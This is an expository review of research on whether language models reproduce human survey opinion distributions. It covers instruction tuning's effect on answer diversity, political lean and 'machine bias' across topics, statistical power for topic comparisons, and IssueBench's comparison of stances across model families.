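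Many opinion questions lie close to that point, since the World Values Survey answers in *Speak vs. Know* had an average entropy of 0.77. Pollsters are also usually most interested in questions that divide people, where tuning is least likely to help.

The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.94, but it was between averages over many questions. Individual questions vary far more. A regression that included the model, the dataset and the entropy of the human answers explained only 17% of the variation in error.

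Hu and colleagues' explanation rests on the two directions of the KL divergence. Training a base model amounts to minimising KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's. If people split 50/50 on a question and the model splits 99/1, KL(P‖Q) is 2.33 bits, a heavy penalty for nearly ignoring an answer that half the people chose. Reinforcement learning, the stage of tuning that rewards highly rated replies, instead minimises KL(Q‖P), where P is now a distribution that favours those replies. For the same 50/50 and 99/1 splits, KL(Q‖P) is only 0.92 bits, so the penalty for dropping a common answer is much smaller.

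This is a good explanation of why a tuned model keeps choosing the same option. It is less convincing for SimBench, where tuned models wrote percentages. A model that always gives the most highly rated reply could still describe a divided public correctly, because that reply can be "fifty-fifty".

Part of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models often give the answer letters nearly even probabilities. A base model can therefore do well on a divisive question without any information about how people divide.

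To find out how tuning produces its overall effect, Hu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis. This splits an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. The intermediate variable here is M, the entropy of the model's answer. With X equal to 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model, and Y standing for the SimBench score, they fitted two equations:

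M = a · X + controls

Y = c′ · X + b · M + controls

The analysis controls for the entropy of the human answers, the model family and the dataset. Tuning reduced the entropy of the model's answers by 0.11 (a). At a given level of tuning, an answer with one more unit of entropy scored 15.60 points higher (b). By narrowing the answers, tuning therefore lowered the score by 1.74 points (a × b, calculated before rounding). Its direct effect (c′) was a gain of 6.46 points, so the total effect was a gain of 4.72 points.

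Hu's team attributes the direct effect, c′, to better instruction following, but c′ includes every effect of tuning except the change in entropy. It also includes the effect of changing methods, since the base models gave letter probabilities and the tuned models wrote percentages. When the researchers read letter probabilities from the tuned models instead, every model did far worse and many scored well below 0. With that method, the total effect of tuning would probably have been negative. The equations also assume that extra entropy helps equally on every question, although it should help where people disagree and hurt where they agree.

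The average gain of 4.72 points conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |

Instruction tuning worsened the match for smaller models and improved it for larger ones, with the effect reversing somewhere above 10 billion parameters. Small models may simply be bad at writing sensible percentages, as Meister and colleagues found.

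Training on human behaviour has a different effect from ordinary tuning. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on the results of psychology experiments, scored 8.54, better than the base model but well below the ordinary tuned version. Centaur did best on questions that divided people, unlike the tuned version. Among the 8-billion-parameter versions, however, the one trained on experiments did better than the ordinary tuned one, scoring 14.50 compared with −0.15.

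### The same method before and after tuning

Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the change of method by testing base and tuned versions in both ways. They used 59 questions on the economy from a 2019 Pew survey and asked about the whole public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. To simulate people, they had each model answer in its own words, as if in an interview, and used another model to sort the replies into Pew's answer options. The table gives the average total variation distance, where lower is better and equal shares would score 0.271:

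| Model | Percentages, base | Percentages, tuned | Simulated people, base | Simulated people, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Tuning slightly improved the percentages given by the two larger models. It made the simulated people much worse in all three pairs, by 0.12 to 0.20. This is the clearest evidence that the effect of tuning depends on the task, although it comes from only three pairs of fairly small models and one subject. The base models' simulated people were not very accurate either, scoring about the same as giving every answer an equal share.

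Tuning also widened the differences between simulated groups, from about 70% of the real differences in base models to about twice the real differences in tuned models. A researcher using a tuned model to study polarisation would therefore greatly overestimate it.

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, studied what simulated people say in their own words rather than which option they pick. They compared the base and tuned versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral lines. In their first experiment, the model continued a text in which someone states their identity and their attitude toward a group, such as a gay person who dislikes straight people, and is then asked for an opinion of that group. There were 450 combinations, and GPT-4o classified the replies.

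Given the same text, about 1% of the base models' replies and 40% of the tuned models' contained moral commentary. The tuned models spoke as an AI assistant in two-thirds of their replies. When told not to, they did so in about a quarter, but they refused more often. Even with that instruction, their replies agreed with the stated attitude nearly 20 percentage points less often than the base models' did. A third of the prompts called for dislike of the other group. About a third of the base models' replies expressed it, but only 9% of the instructed tuned models' replies contained anything negative about that group.

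The gap was close to zero when the identities were political parties and large when they were favourite colours. When the researchers asked for opinions of cargo shorts, tuned models were slightly more likely than base models to give one. The experiment measures whether a model's answers fit the identity it is given, but because it had no human respondents, it can't show whether real people would answer the same way.

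Unlike the first experiment, the second had human responses to compare with the models' answers. Lyman and colleagues gave the models the traits of 1,322 Americans who had each written four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. Refusals almost disappeared. Tuned models were usually better at producing a plain list of four words, while base models tended to keep writing after the fourth. One small model failed so often in both its base and tuned versions that the researchers left it out of the analysis.

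Neither the base models nor the tuned models were closer to the human lists on every measure. The tuned models mentioned social groups about as often as people did, while the base models did so too often. But the base models were too negative and the tuned models too positive, and tuning moved the share of extreme descriptions further from the human figure. Real respondents described Republicans in more negative and extreme terms than Democrats. The base models reproduced this difference, but the tuned models mostly removed it, which may be desirable in an assistant but makes a simulated electorate less accurate.

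### Why the two studies' scores are not comparable

The two studies use different scoring formulas, so a model that gives every option an equal share can score above 0.80 in OpinionQA but always averages 0 in SimBench. For OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues also collected default answers, with no population named, from the probabilities that models gave each answer letter. Tuned models do worst with this method. For SimBench, Hu and colleagues named the population and let tuned models write percentages. No model appears in both studies, so we can't use the difference between the older and newer results to measure how much models have improved.

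Even on the OpinionQA questions, SimBench's results aren't directly comparable with those of Santurkar's team, who removed "Refused" before scoring. The sample question printed in the SimBench paper still includes it as one of five options. The baseline gives each option an equal share, so it would give "Refused" a fifth of the answers, though almost nobody chooses it. This makes the baseline easier to beat. If people split 40/30/20/10 over the other four options and nobody refused, a model that gave each of the four 25% and "Refused" nothing would score 33. The top scores of about 60 on OpinionQA may partly reflect how few people refuse.

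### Models released in 2026

SimBench's 45 models all date from 2025 or earlier. The closest comparable result for a newer model comes from Grief-Albert and colleagues, who also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for percentages on their 59 economic questions. Its average total variation distance was 0.142, compared with 0.185 for the best open model they tested and 0.271 for giving every answer an equal share.

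*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports much smaller errors. It tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 against a model that Imam's company develops. On questions that the company's model had not seen in training, the two Claude models had distances of 0.037 and 0.033. But the task was much easier, because the prompt included the national result and the models only had to adjust it for a group, such as an age band.

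The models' contribution is clearer in a set of 2,145 group results from recent surveys. Using the national figure for every group gave a distance of 0.051, while the Claude models gave distances of 0.037 to 0.039. Starting with the national figure and adding the gap between the group and the nation in the previous survey gave 0.041. The newest models were therefore only slightly better than this simple calculation.

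How closely recent models match human opinion still depends heavily on how they are asked to answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 on World Values Survey questions. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence from human answers (lower means a closer match) was 0.037 to 0.046 when they wrote percentages, and 0.23 to 0.38 when they had to name a single answer for each simulated person.

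The lack of variety among simulated people also distorts experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found this with 15 social science studies. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' average answers by the spread of the answers. If simulated people's answers hardly vary, dividing by the small spread makes a modest difference look large. Effects from leading general-purpose models were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, on a scale where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The error was 0.22 for a model that Ye and colleagues had trained to reproduce the human spread.

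## Testing whether the match holds from topic to topic

A comparison across topics should examine both the size and the political direction of a model's errors. If a model overestimates support for stricter gun laws by 10 points and underestimates support for legal abortion by 10 points, the two errors are equally large, but the simulated public is too liberal on guns and too conservative on abortion.

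To measure direction, a researcher chooses one answer to each question in advance, such as the more liberal one. The error on question q is then the share of the model's answers that fall on it, m(q), minus the share of people who chose it, h(q):

e(q) = m(q) − h(q)

The average of the absolute errors is their typical size, and the average of the signed errors is the model's lean. If the error is +10 points on every question, both are 10, and a pollster can correct the model's estimates by subtracting 10 points. If the error is +10 on half the questions and −10 on the rest, the typical size is still 10 but the lean is 0, and subtracting the same number from every estimate would not reduce the typical error.

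### Which groups a model matches on each topic

Santurkar and colleagues studied direction by finding the group that each model matched best on each of 23 topics. For a trait such as ideology, they averaged the model's alignment score with each group over all the topics and took the group with the highest average. They then counted how often that group also came first on a single topic:

consistency = (topics on which the best group overall also comes first) / (all topics)

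A model that matches liberals best overall, and on 14 of the 23 topics, has a consistency of 0.61 for ideology. The researchers averaged this figure over ideology, income, religion and other traits:

| Model | Type | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ada | base | 0.622 |
| j1-grande | base | 0.612 |
| j1-jumbo | base | 0.612 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | tuned | 0.575 |
| text-davinci-003 | tuned | 0.575 |
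| davinci | base | 0.562 |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | 0.502 |
| text-davinci-001 | tuned | 0.405 |
| text-ada-001 | tuned | 0.388 |

Santurkar's team calls these scores fairly low, but they are well above chance. The Pew data divide people by 12 traits, with 2 to 12 groups for each. If all 12 traits count equally, a model that matched a random group on each topic would score about 0.24, or slightly more because the best group overall is chosen using the same topics.

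The consistency measure doesn't account for how narrowly the best-matching group leads the others. The overall alignment scores of text-davinci-001 for six levels of education range only from 0.712 to 0.714, so a handful of questions could change which level it matches best. For text-ada-001, the scores for conservatives and moderates differ by 0.001. These two models have the lowest consistency, perhaps because they match most groups about equally badly rather than because their opinions change from topic to topic. High consistency can also be misleading, because a base model that spreads its answers evenly will keep matching whichever group is most evenly divided.

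Religion is the best-known exception to the liberal lean of OpenAI's tuned models. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 match conservatives best on it. OpinionQA has only 12 questions on religion and four on abortion, compared with 73 on guns and 155 on attitudes to gender. A reversal on 12 questions is a good reason to ask more questions about religion, but it is weak evidence that the models are conservative about religion in general. Some questions count towards several topics, so two topics can give similar results because they share questions.

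### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) gave language models survey questionnaires and concluded that the direction of the error has no pattern. They were responding to two rival views. One, which they call "representativity", is that simulated respondents can stand in for real ones. The other, "social bias", is that models favour particular groups. *Synthetic social data* (2025) describes the second view as the assumption that models mainly reflect the perspectives of dominant groups.

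Boelaert and colleagues find that language models cannot yet replace people in research on opinions and attitudes. They report that the models' answers on each topic have a strong bias and low variance, so they cluster tightly around the wrong value, and that the bias varies randomly from one topic to the next. The researchers call this pattern *machine bias*.

With machine bias, a model's answers might resemble those of wealthy graduates on one topic and those of rural pensioners on the next. If a model always favoured graduates, a researcher could correct for this by giving simulated graduates less weight, but that doesn't work when the favoured group changes with the topic. The errors may also cancel out when averaged over many topics, making the model look politically balanced even though it gets every topic wrong.

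*Machine Bias* describes the bias as varying by topic in its published abstract but by question in its preprint. The difference matters because ten test questions about housing would reveal the direction of the error on an eleventh if the bias varies by topic, but not if it varies by question.

An older experiment illustrates strong bias and low variance. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 answer as 5,441 invented people, whose traits were drawn at random from the distributions in the 2020 American National Election Studies. Over ten runs, an average of 57.4% of these people voted for Joe Biden, close to the 58.9% of real respondents. The researchers also asked one question on each of ten other topics, and the simulated answers differed significantly from the real ones on every topic except income inequality.

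With so many respondents, a gap of about two points is enough to fail that test, but some of the gaps were enormous. About 90% of the simulated people thought that growing racial and ethnic diversity made the United States a better place to live. Among real respondents, 54% of white people and 55% of Black people thought so. On same-sex marriage, the model even reversed a difference between groups:

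| Approve of same-sex marriage | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 77% |
| Black | 57% | 96% |

Sun and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's training to be harmless pushed it towards inoffensive answers. If so, its errors depend on how offensive an answer would be, and a researcher who looked only at which social group the answers resembled might see no pattern. One question per topic is also too few to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the wording.

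### A steady political lean

Many other studies find that models lean left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews this work, though it also cites a study by Ceron and colleagues in which models leaned left on some topics and right on others. Motoki and colleagues (2025) also found that the degree and direction of ChatGPT's skew depended on the theme.

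*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for a steady lean. All six models it tested were left of centre on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, with averages from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). They were also left of centre on a 25-item Pew battery. A third test compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans, one question at a time. The lean appeared on a large majority of the politically salient questions, so it did not come from a few extreme answers, as a lean in an average could.

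However, the lean changed when the prompt hinted at the politics of the person asking. The models' answers moved right for a conservative about eight times as much as they moved left for a progressive. Such tests may therefore partly measure the models' inferences about who is asking.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on 20 role-played scenarios, from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), so a model's average lean can be compared with how much it varies. Seven models averaged between 19 and 39. Claude averaged 24.8, with a standard deviation of 13.0 across scenarios, so it was probably on the liberal side in nearly all of them. Grok averaged −7.8 with a standard deviation of 30.8, so its direction depended heavily on the scenario. A steady lean describes Claude well in this test, while Grok is closer to machine bias. These scores don't show how far either model is from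 the public, because zero is the middle of the scale, not the position of the average voter.

The kind of question can matter as much as its topic. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared how models answered Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, with how they voted on real Swiss referendums. On Smartvote, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and steadily less with parties further to the right, with an average correlation of −0.77. On the referendums, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP.

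Two of Barmettler's models voted No on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. A model that tends to vote against change will look right-wing when the proposal is progressive and left-wing when it is conservative. As with harmless answers, its political errors can look random even though they come from a consistent tendency.

Some apparent differences between topics may also come from the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, using several prompting strategies. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 model-issue combinations (55%). Changing the prompt's language altered the answers most.

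Machine bias is compatible with a steady lean, because a model's errors can vary widely from question to question and still lean one way on average. Suppose the errors average 5 points in the liberal direction, with a standard deviation of 15. A test with enough questions will correctly show that the model leans left. But if the errors follow a bell curve, the model will be too conservative on about 37% of questions. Shifting every answer 5 points in the conservative direction would barely improve the model's accuracy.

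The existing studies support the claim that models tend to lean left, especially on abstract political statements, but they don't support treating that lean as constant. Most tests of political lean contain only political questions, so they can't show how models err on shopping or medical care.

### Predicting the size of the error

Gong and colleagues looked for topics with smaller errors. They inferred in several steps that GPT-4o-mini seemed to do better than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender when it wrote percentages for their 84 policy questions.

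First, they had GPT-4.5 sort the questions into ten topics. They used another OpenAI model to turn each question's wording into a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then reduced each list to 100 numbers, which have no agreed individual meanings, and fitted a regression that predicted the model's error from these numbers, the demographic group and the type of prompt. Finally, they checked which topics were associated with the numbers that predicted small errors.

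The 87th number had the largest effect. A question one standard deviation higher on it had an error 0.016 lower. The average error was 0.090 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 87th number had a correlation of 0.43 with the abortion label. The 35th number lowered the error by 0.015 and had a correlation of 0.48 with the label for race and gender.

These links are loose. A correlation of 0.43 means that the abortion label accounts for only 18% of the variation in the 87th number. Other numbers also work in the opposite direction. Gong and colleagues report how five of the numbers correlate with each topic. Multiplying each correlation by that number's effect on the error gives its contribution to the link between the topic and the error. For abortion, the other four numbers cancel about two-thirds of the benefit from the 87th. For race and gender, they cancel about two-fifths of the benefit from the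 35th. The race and gender finding is somewhat firmer, but both findings are hypotheses about a single model, as Gong and colleagues say.

Their regression was more successful at predicting errors on new questions, where its best version explained 53% of the variation. That figure is its R-squared, 0.526:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual error − predicted error)² / Σ(actual error − average error)²

The regression scored 0.526, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average error. Its typical miss was therefore √(1 − 0.526), or 69%, of what guessing the average would give. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.068, so the typical miss would still be about 0.047, over half the average error. A pollster could use the regression to separate safer questions from riskier ones, but not to learn how wrong a particular answer is.

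The 0.526 also reflects more than topic, because this version let the effect of a question's wording differ between demographic groups. A simpler version without that feature scored 0.312. Both did slightly better on the new questions than on those used to fit them, which suggests that the new questions happened to be easy to predict. The best version for predicting the gap between people's average opinion and the model's scored only about 0.27, and it predicted the gap's size but not its direction.

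Mao, Tao and Wang (2026), in *MindVote*, compared topics using social media polls instead of surveys. They had 15 models predict the vote percentages in 1,959 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. The average alignment score was highest for social issues (0.863), followed by lifestyle (0.857), careers (0.844), entertainment (0.838) and technology (0.830). Mao and colleagues attribute the lower scores for technology and entertainment to the jargon and fast-changing slang of those communities.

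With this many polls, a gap of 0.033 is unlikely to be chance, but it may not reflect the models' knowledge. Mao and colleagues give the score for equal shares only for the whole collection (0.701). If that score were 0.033 higher for social issues than for technology, the difference alone could explain the gap. The order of the topics also depends on the model, as does the size of the gap between social issues and technology. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.925 on social issues and 0.868 on technology, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.892 and 0.889.

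### Verasight's test of GPT-5.2

Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, found much larger differences between topics. They wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of its own human panel and so has a commercial interest in simulated respondents doing badly. In December 2025, Verasight invited researchers to submit questions and put them to 2,000 US adults. GPT-5.2 then answered as each of these people, given traits such as age, race, education, income, state, ideology, party and 2024 vote.

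The main analysis covers 52 questions that allowed one answer, with 305 answer options in total. For each option, Morris and Leff took the gap between the human and simulated shares. The average gap was 14.5 percentage points overall, 12.1 on politics and 23.4 on health care, the best and worst of six categories. Single questions varied even more:

| Question | Average gap per option (points) |
|---|---|
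| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 |
| Interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 |
| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 |
| Trends in customer service | 27 |
| Whether workers who know AI are less likely to lose their jobs | 29 |
| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
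| Whether employers respect online degrees equally | 33 |

These figures exclude questions that allowed several answers. GPT-5.2 did so badly on those questions that Morris and Leff advise against using it. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had picked.

Morris and Leff offer two reasons for the advantage on politics: the training data contain a lot about it because the news media discuss it constantly, and people's party predicts their political answers well. Their examples support the second reason. The training data can't contain much about a hypothetical theme park, yet the model predicted interest in it well, presumably because Trump's voters like the idea and his opponents don't. But the model's error was 29 points on AI and jobs, which the media have discussed at length.

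Partisan questions may also be easier because a model's errors about the two parties can cancel out. Suppose half the sample are Republicans and half are Democrats, and 90% of Republicans but only 10% of Democrats agree with a statement. A model that makes every Republican agree and every Democrat disagree still gets the total exactly right, at 50%, because it is 10 points too high for Republicans and 10 points too low for Democrats. If instead 60% of each party think employers respect online degrees, a model that gives everyone the most likely answer produces 100%, which is 40 points too high. The lack of variety among simulated people would therefore distort totals most on questions that don't divide the parties, even if the model knew both topics equally well.

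The personas make this more likely, because they included each person's party and 2024 vote. Knowing that someone voted for Trump helps a lot in predicting their answer about a Trump theme park, but very little in predicting their answer about their medical care. Verasight would have to repeat the test without those two traits to find out how much they contributed. Its first study also supplied each person's party, and the simulated figure for Trump's approval was off by about four points. But according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, results quickly became inaccurate beyond Trump approval and the party vote.

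However, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) found that adding administrative data and people's attitudes to the personas sometimes made the results worse. In *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), the average error ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, a wider range than the gap between politics and health care.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), whose personas also included party, supports the idea that party matters but shows its limits. Three open models correctly predicted over 60% of individual answers about the competence of parties, the performance of the government and trust in institutions, but only 40% to 60% of those about political participation and the economic outlook. On a question about sovereignty, language models got only 23.3% right, although the answers were fairly predictable, since a random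 forest, a standard statistical model, got 56.1%.

The number of answer options could produce a gap between topics without any difference in accuracy. For a question with k options, the average gap per option is

average gap = 2 × TVD / k

where TVD is the total variation distance. If politics questions had six options on average and health questions had three, gaps of 12.1 and 23.4 points would correspond to distances of about 0.36 and 0.35. The model would then be equally wrong on both. Morris and Leff don't report the number of options by category, so their figures can't rule this out.

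The formula also limits which questions can appear among the worst, because the average gap on a question with ten options can't exceed 20 points, however bad the simulation is. Over all 52 questions, a gap of 14.5 points per option equals an average distance of about 0.43, which means about 43 of every 100 simulated answers would have to move to a different option to match the human distribution.

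Gong and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of options, but it could still matter in other studies, because their questions had only two, four or five options and their measure doesn't automatically shrink as options are added. Studies that count exact matches have the opposite problem, because longer scales lower their scores. Random guessing is right 25% of the time with four options but only 9% of the time on a scale from 0 to 10, which is why such scales are among the worst results in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*.

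### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a researcher tests a model on ten questions about education and ten about policing. The average alignment scores are 0.84 and 0.80, and the scores within each topic have a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of each average is

0.08 / √10 = 0.025

and the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.025² + 0.025²) = 0.036

The difference of 0.04 is therefore about 1.1 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both topics in general, chance would still produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.035 to 0.115, so the model might be slightly worse on education or much better, and the test provides very little evidence either way.

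With 32 questions on each topic, a difference of 0.04 would be two standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a researcher would need about 63 questions per topic. Simulating more people would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason, the effective sample size in Gong and colleagues' study is the 84 questions, not the 1,680 cases.

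Comparing only the best and worst of many topics makes chance differences look larger. If a model matched human opinion equally well on 23 topics, and each topic had ten questions whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, the best and worst topic averages would typically differ by about 0.10 by chance.

Verasight's six categories average fewer than nine questions each. If errors on single questions had a standard deviation of 8 points and every category had nine questions, chance alone would typically put the best and worst categories about 7 points apart. The published gap was 11.3 points. The categories probably do differ, but the real difference may be much smaller than that.

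### Steps for comparing topics

1. Assign every question to a single topic before scoring any model. Have two people do this independently, because the boundaries are often unclear. Mao and colleagues' annotators reached only moderate agreement on ambiguous polls.
2. Calculate how many questions the comparison needs. With fewer than about 30 per topic, only large differences will stand out from chance.
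3. Keep everything else the same, including the respondents, the way of obtaining answers and the number of options. If the personas include party or past votes, run the test again without them.
4. Calculate the score for equal shares, and the match between two halves of the human sample, separately for each topic. A model can predict one topic better than another and still score lower on it, if equal shares also score much lower there.
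5. Report the average size of the error, the average error with its sign, and how much the signed errors vary. On political topics, it also helps to report whether the model is closer to Democrats or to Republicans. Other topics need a different direction, such as satisfied or dissatisfied.
6. Test the difference by shuffling the topic labels among the questions several thousand times and counting how often the shuffled topics differ by as much as the real ones. Keep all the results for a question together when shuffling, and say how many topics were compared.
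7. Repeat the test with new questions on the same topics, including some that reverse the wording. If a model is too liberal on five questions about policing and too conservative on the next five, the topic doesn't determine the direction of its errors.

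## Testing whether different model families answer alike

If Claude, GPT and Gemini make the same mistakes, getting the same answer from all three gives a researcher little more reason to trust it than getting it from one.

Suppose people split 40/30/30 over three options, and three invented models answer as follows. The distances are total variation distances.

| Model | Answers (%) | Distance from people | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
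|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70/20/10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | 65/25/10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 10/30/60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |

Models A and B give almost the same answers, and both are far from the public. A and C are equally far from the public, but 60 of every 100 of A's answers would have to change to match C's. A study of model families therefore has to report each model's distance from the public, which shows that A and B fail to match it, and the distances between models, which show that A and C are not interchangeable.

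The two kinds of distance also limit each other:

TVD(A, B) ≤ TVD(A, people) + TVD(B, people)

If two models are each within 0.05 of the public, they can't be more than 0.10 apart, so accurate models have to resemble each other. Similar models can still be inaccurate if they differ from the public in the same way.

Some researchers average the answers of several models, hoping that the errors will cancel. Averaging A and C gives 40/25/35, which is only 0.05 from the public. Averaging A and B gives 67.5/22.5/10, which is 0.275 away and slightly worse than B alone. Over many questions, the benefit depends on the correlation r between the two models' signed errors. If neither model leans one way on average and both have errors with a standard deviation of s, the errors of their average have a standard deviation of

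s · √((1 + r) / 2)

Averaging two models' answers cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but by only 5% if r = 0.8. Sampling error in the survey inflates the measured r, because both models' errors are calculated from the same human share.

### Similar stances in writing requests

The largest comparison of default stances, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), uses requests for writing help instead of survey questions. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from real chatbot conversations and used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 that concerned politics. They grouped similar messages and drew 212 issues from the groups, ranging from the legalization of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars. Annotators also turned real requests into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and kept the users' spelling mistakes.

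Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. The researchers tested 1,000 of the templates, so each model wrote at least 1,000 texts about every neutrally worded issue. Llama 3.1 70B then sorted each text into one of six classes: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or balanced, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. The model's distribution on an issue is the share of its texts in each class.

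The ten models came from six families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Every model put at least half of its texts in a single class on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those, that class favored one side.

Röttger and colleagues compared pairs of models by calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their distributions on each neutral issue and averaging it over all 212. Models of different sizes from the same family were less than 0.01 apart. The most different pair, DeepSeek-V3 and one of the Qwen models, was less than 0.03 apart. An earlier version of the study, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), covered eight models from four families, not including DeepSeek or Grok, and found a maximum divergence of 0.02.

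Röttger and colleagues call this similarity striking. The families are clearly alike, but perhaps less so than the average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.03 suggests, because sizeable differences can produce small divergences. If one model supports a policy in 60% of its texts and opposes it in 40%, and another does the reverse, their divergence is only 0.029, although 20 of every 100 texts from one model would have to change to match the other's split. An average divergence of 0.03 is compatible with an average total variation distance of up to about 0.20. For the same-family figure of 0.01, the limit is about 0.12.

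The choice of issues also raises the similarity. Crimes and hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, make up 25 of the 212 issues, and almost any writer would condemn them. It would help to know how much ten human writers would differ if given the same requests.

A dispute about creative writing shows how much such a baseline matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models answer open-ended requests 50 times each and found that different models often wrote nearly the same thing. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. When two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, they still passed the original study's similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time.

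*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that most pairs of models gave more similar answers than pairs of humans did. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person would.

### The exceptions on Chinese politics

The IssueBench models differed most on two issues, both about China. On internet restrictions in China, Qwen and DeepSeek often wrote neutral texts, while the other models leaned clearly against the restrictions. On China's political system, Qwen and DeepSeek wrote favourable texts most often and almost never wrote critical ones. The other models were more negative, especially GPT-4o-mini.

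An average over 212 issues can't reveal a difference limited to a few of them. Completely opposite texts on two issues would add only 2/212, or 0.009, to two models' average divergence. A comparison of families should therefore list the questions with the largest differences as well as the average.

### Distance from Democratic and Republican voters

For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues also had human answers, from the website iSideWith, where millions of volunteers answer political questions. They subtracted the share of voters against each policy from the share in favour, which gives a number between −1 and 1, and did the same with each model's texts. The 2025 version lists the average gaps for the largest model from each of its four families:

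| Gap from | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo 2 13B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Republicans | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| All US respondents | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

With DeepSeek and Grok included, the averages were 0.27 for Democrats and 0.77 for Republicans. Like A and B in the invented example, the models were therefore close to one another and much further from the public as a whole. On eight of the 20 issues, they were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats on the website were almost evenly divided over the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models ranged from −0.51 to −0.47.

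The voter data are weak. People who seek out a political quiz probably hold firmer and more partisan views than the average voter, and no survey weights correct for this. A representative sample might show Republicans closer to the models. The 20 issues are also just those that appeared in both IssueBench and the quiz. These problems can't easily explain a gap of 0.5 between the parties, but they make its exact size unreliable. They don't affect the comparison between models, which uses no human data.

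The scoring also treats a balanced text as halfway between support and opposition, though voters had to answer yes or no in the quiz. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, and its gap from each party would depend only on how united that party was. The gaps would be easier to interpret alongside the results for such a model.

### When a model does the sorting

Llama 3.1 70B classified every text in IssueBench, including those it wrote. Röttger and colleagues tested it on 500 texts that two of them had classified by hand. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.77, and rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged the "only" and "mostly" labels. Llama often got the strength of a text's stance wrong but almost never mistook support for opposition. It did equally well on 900 texts from the final data.

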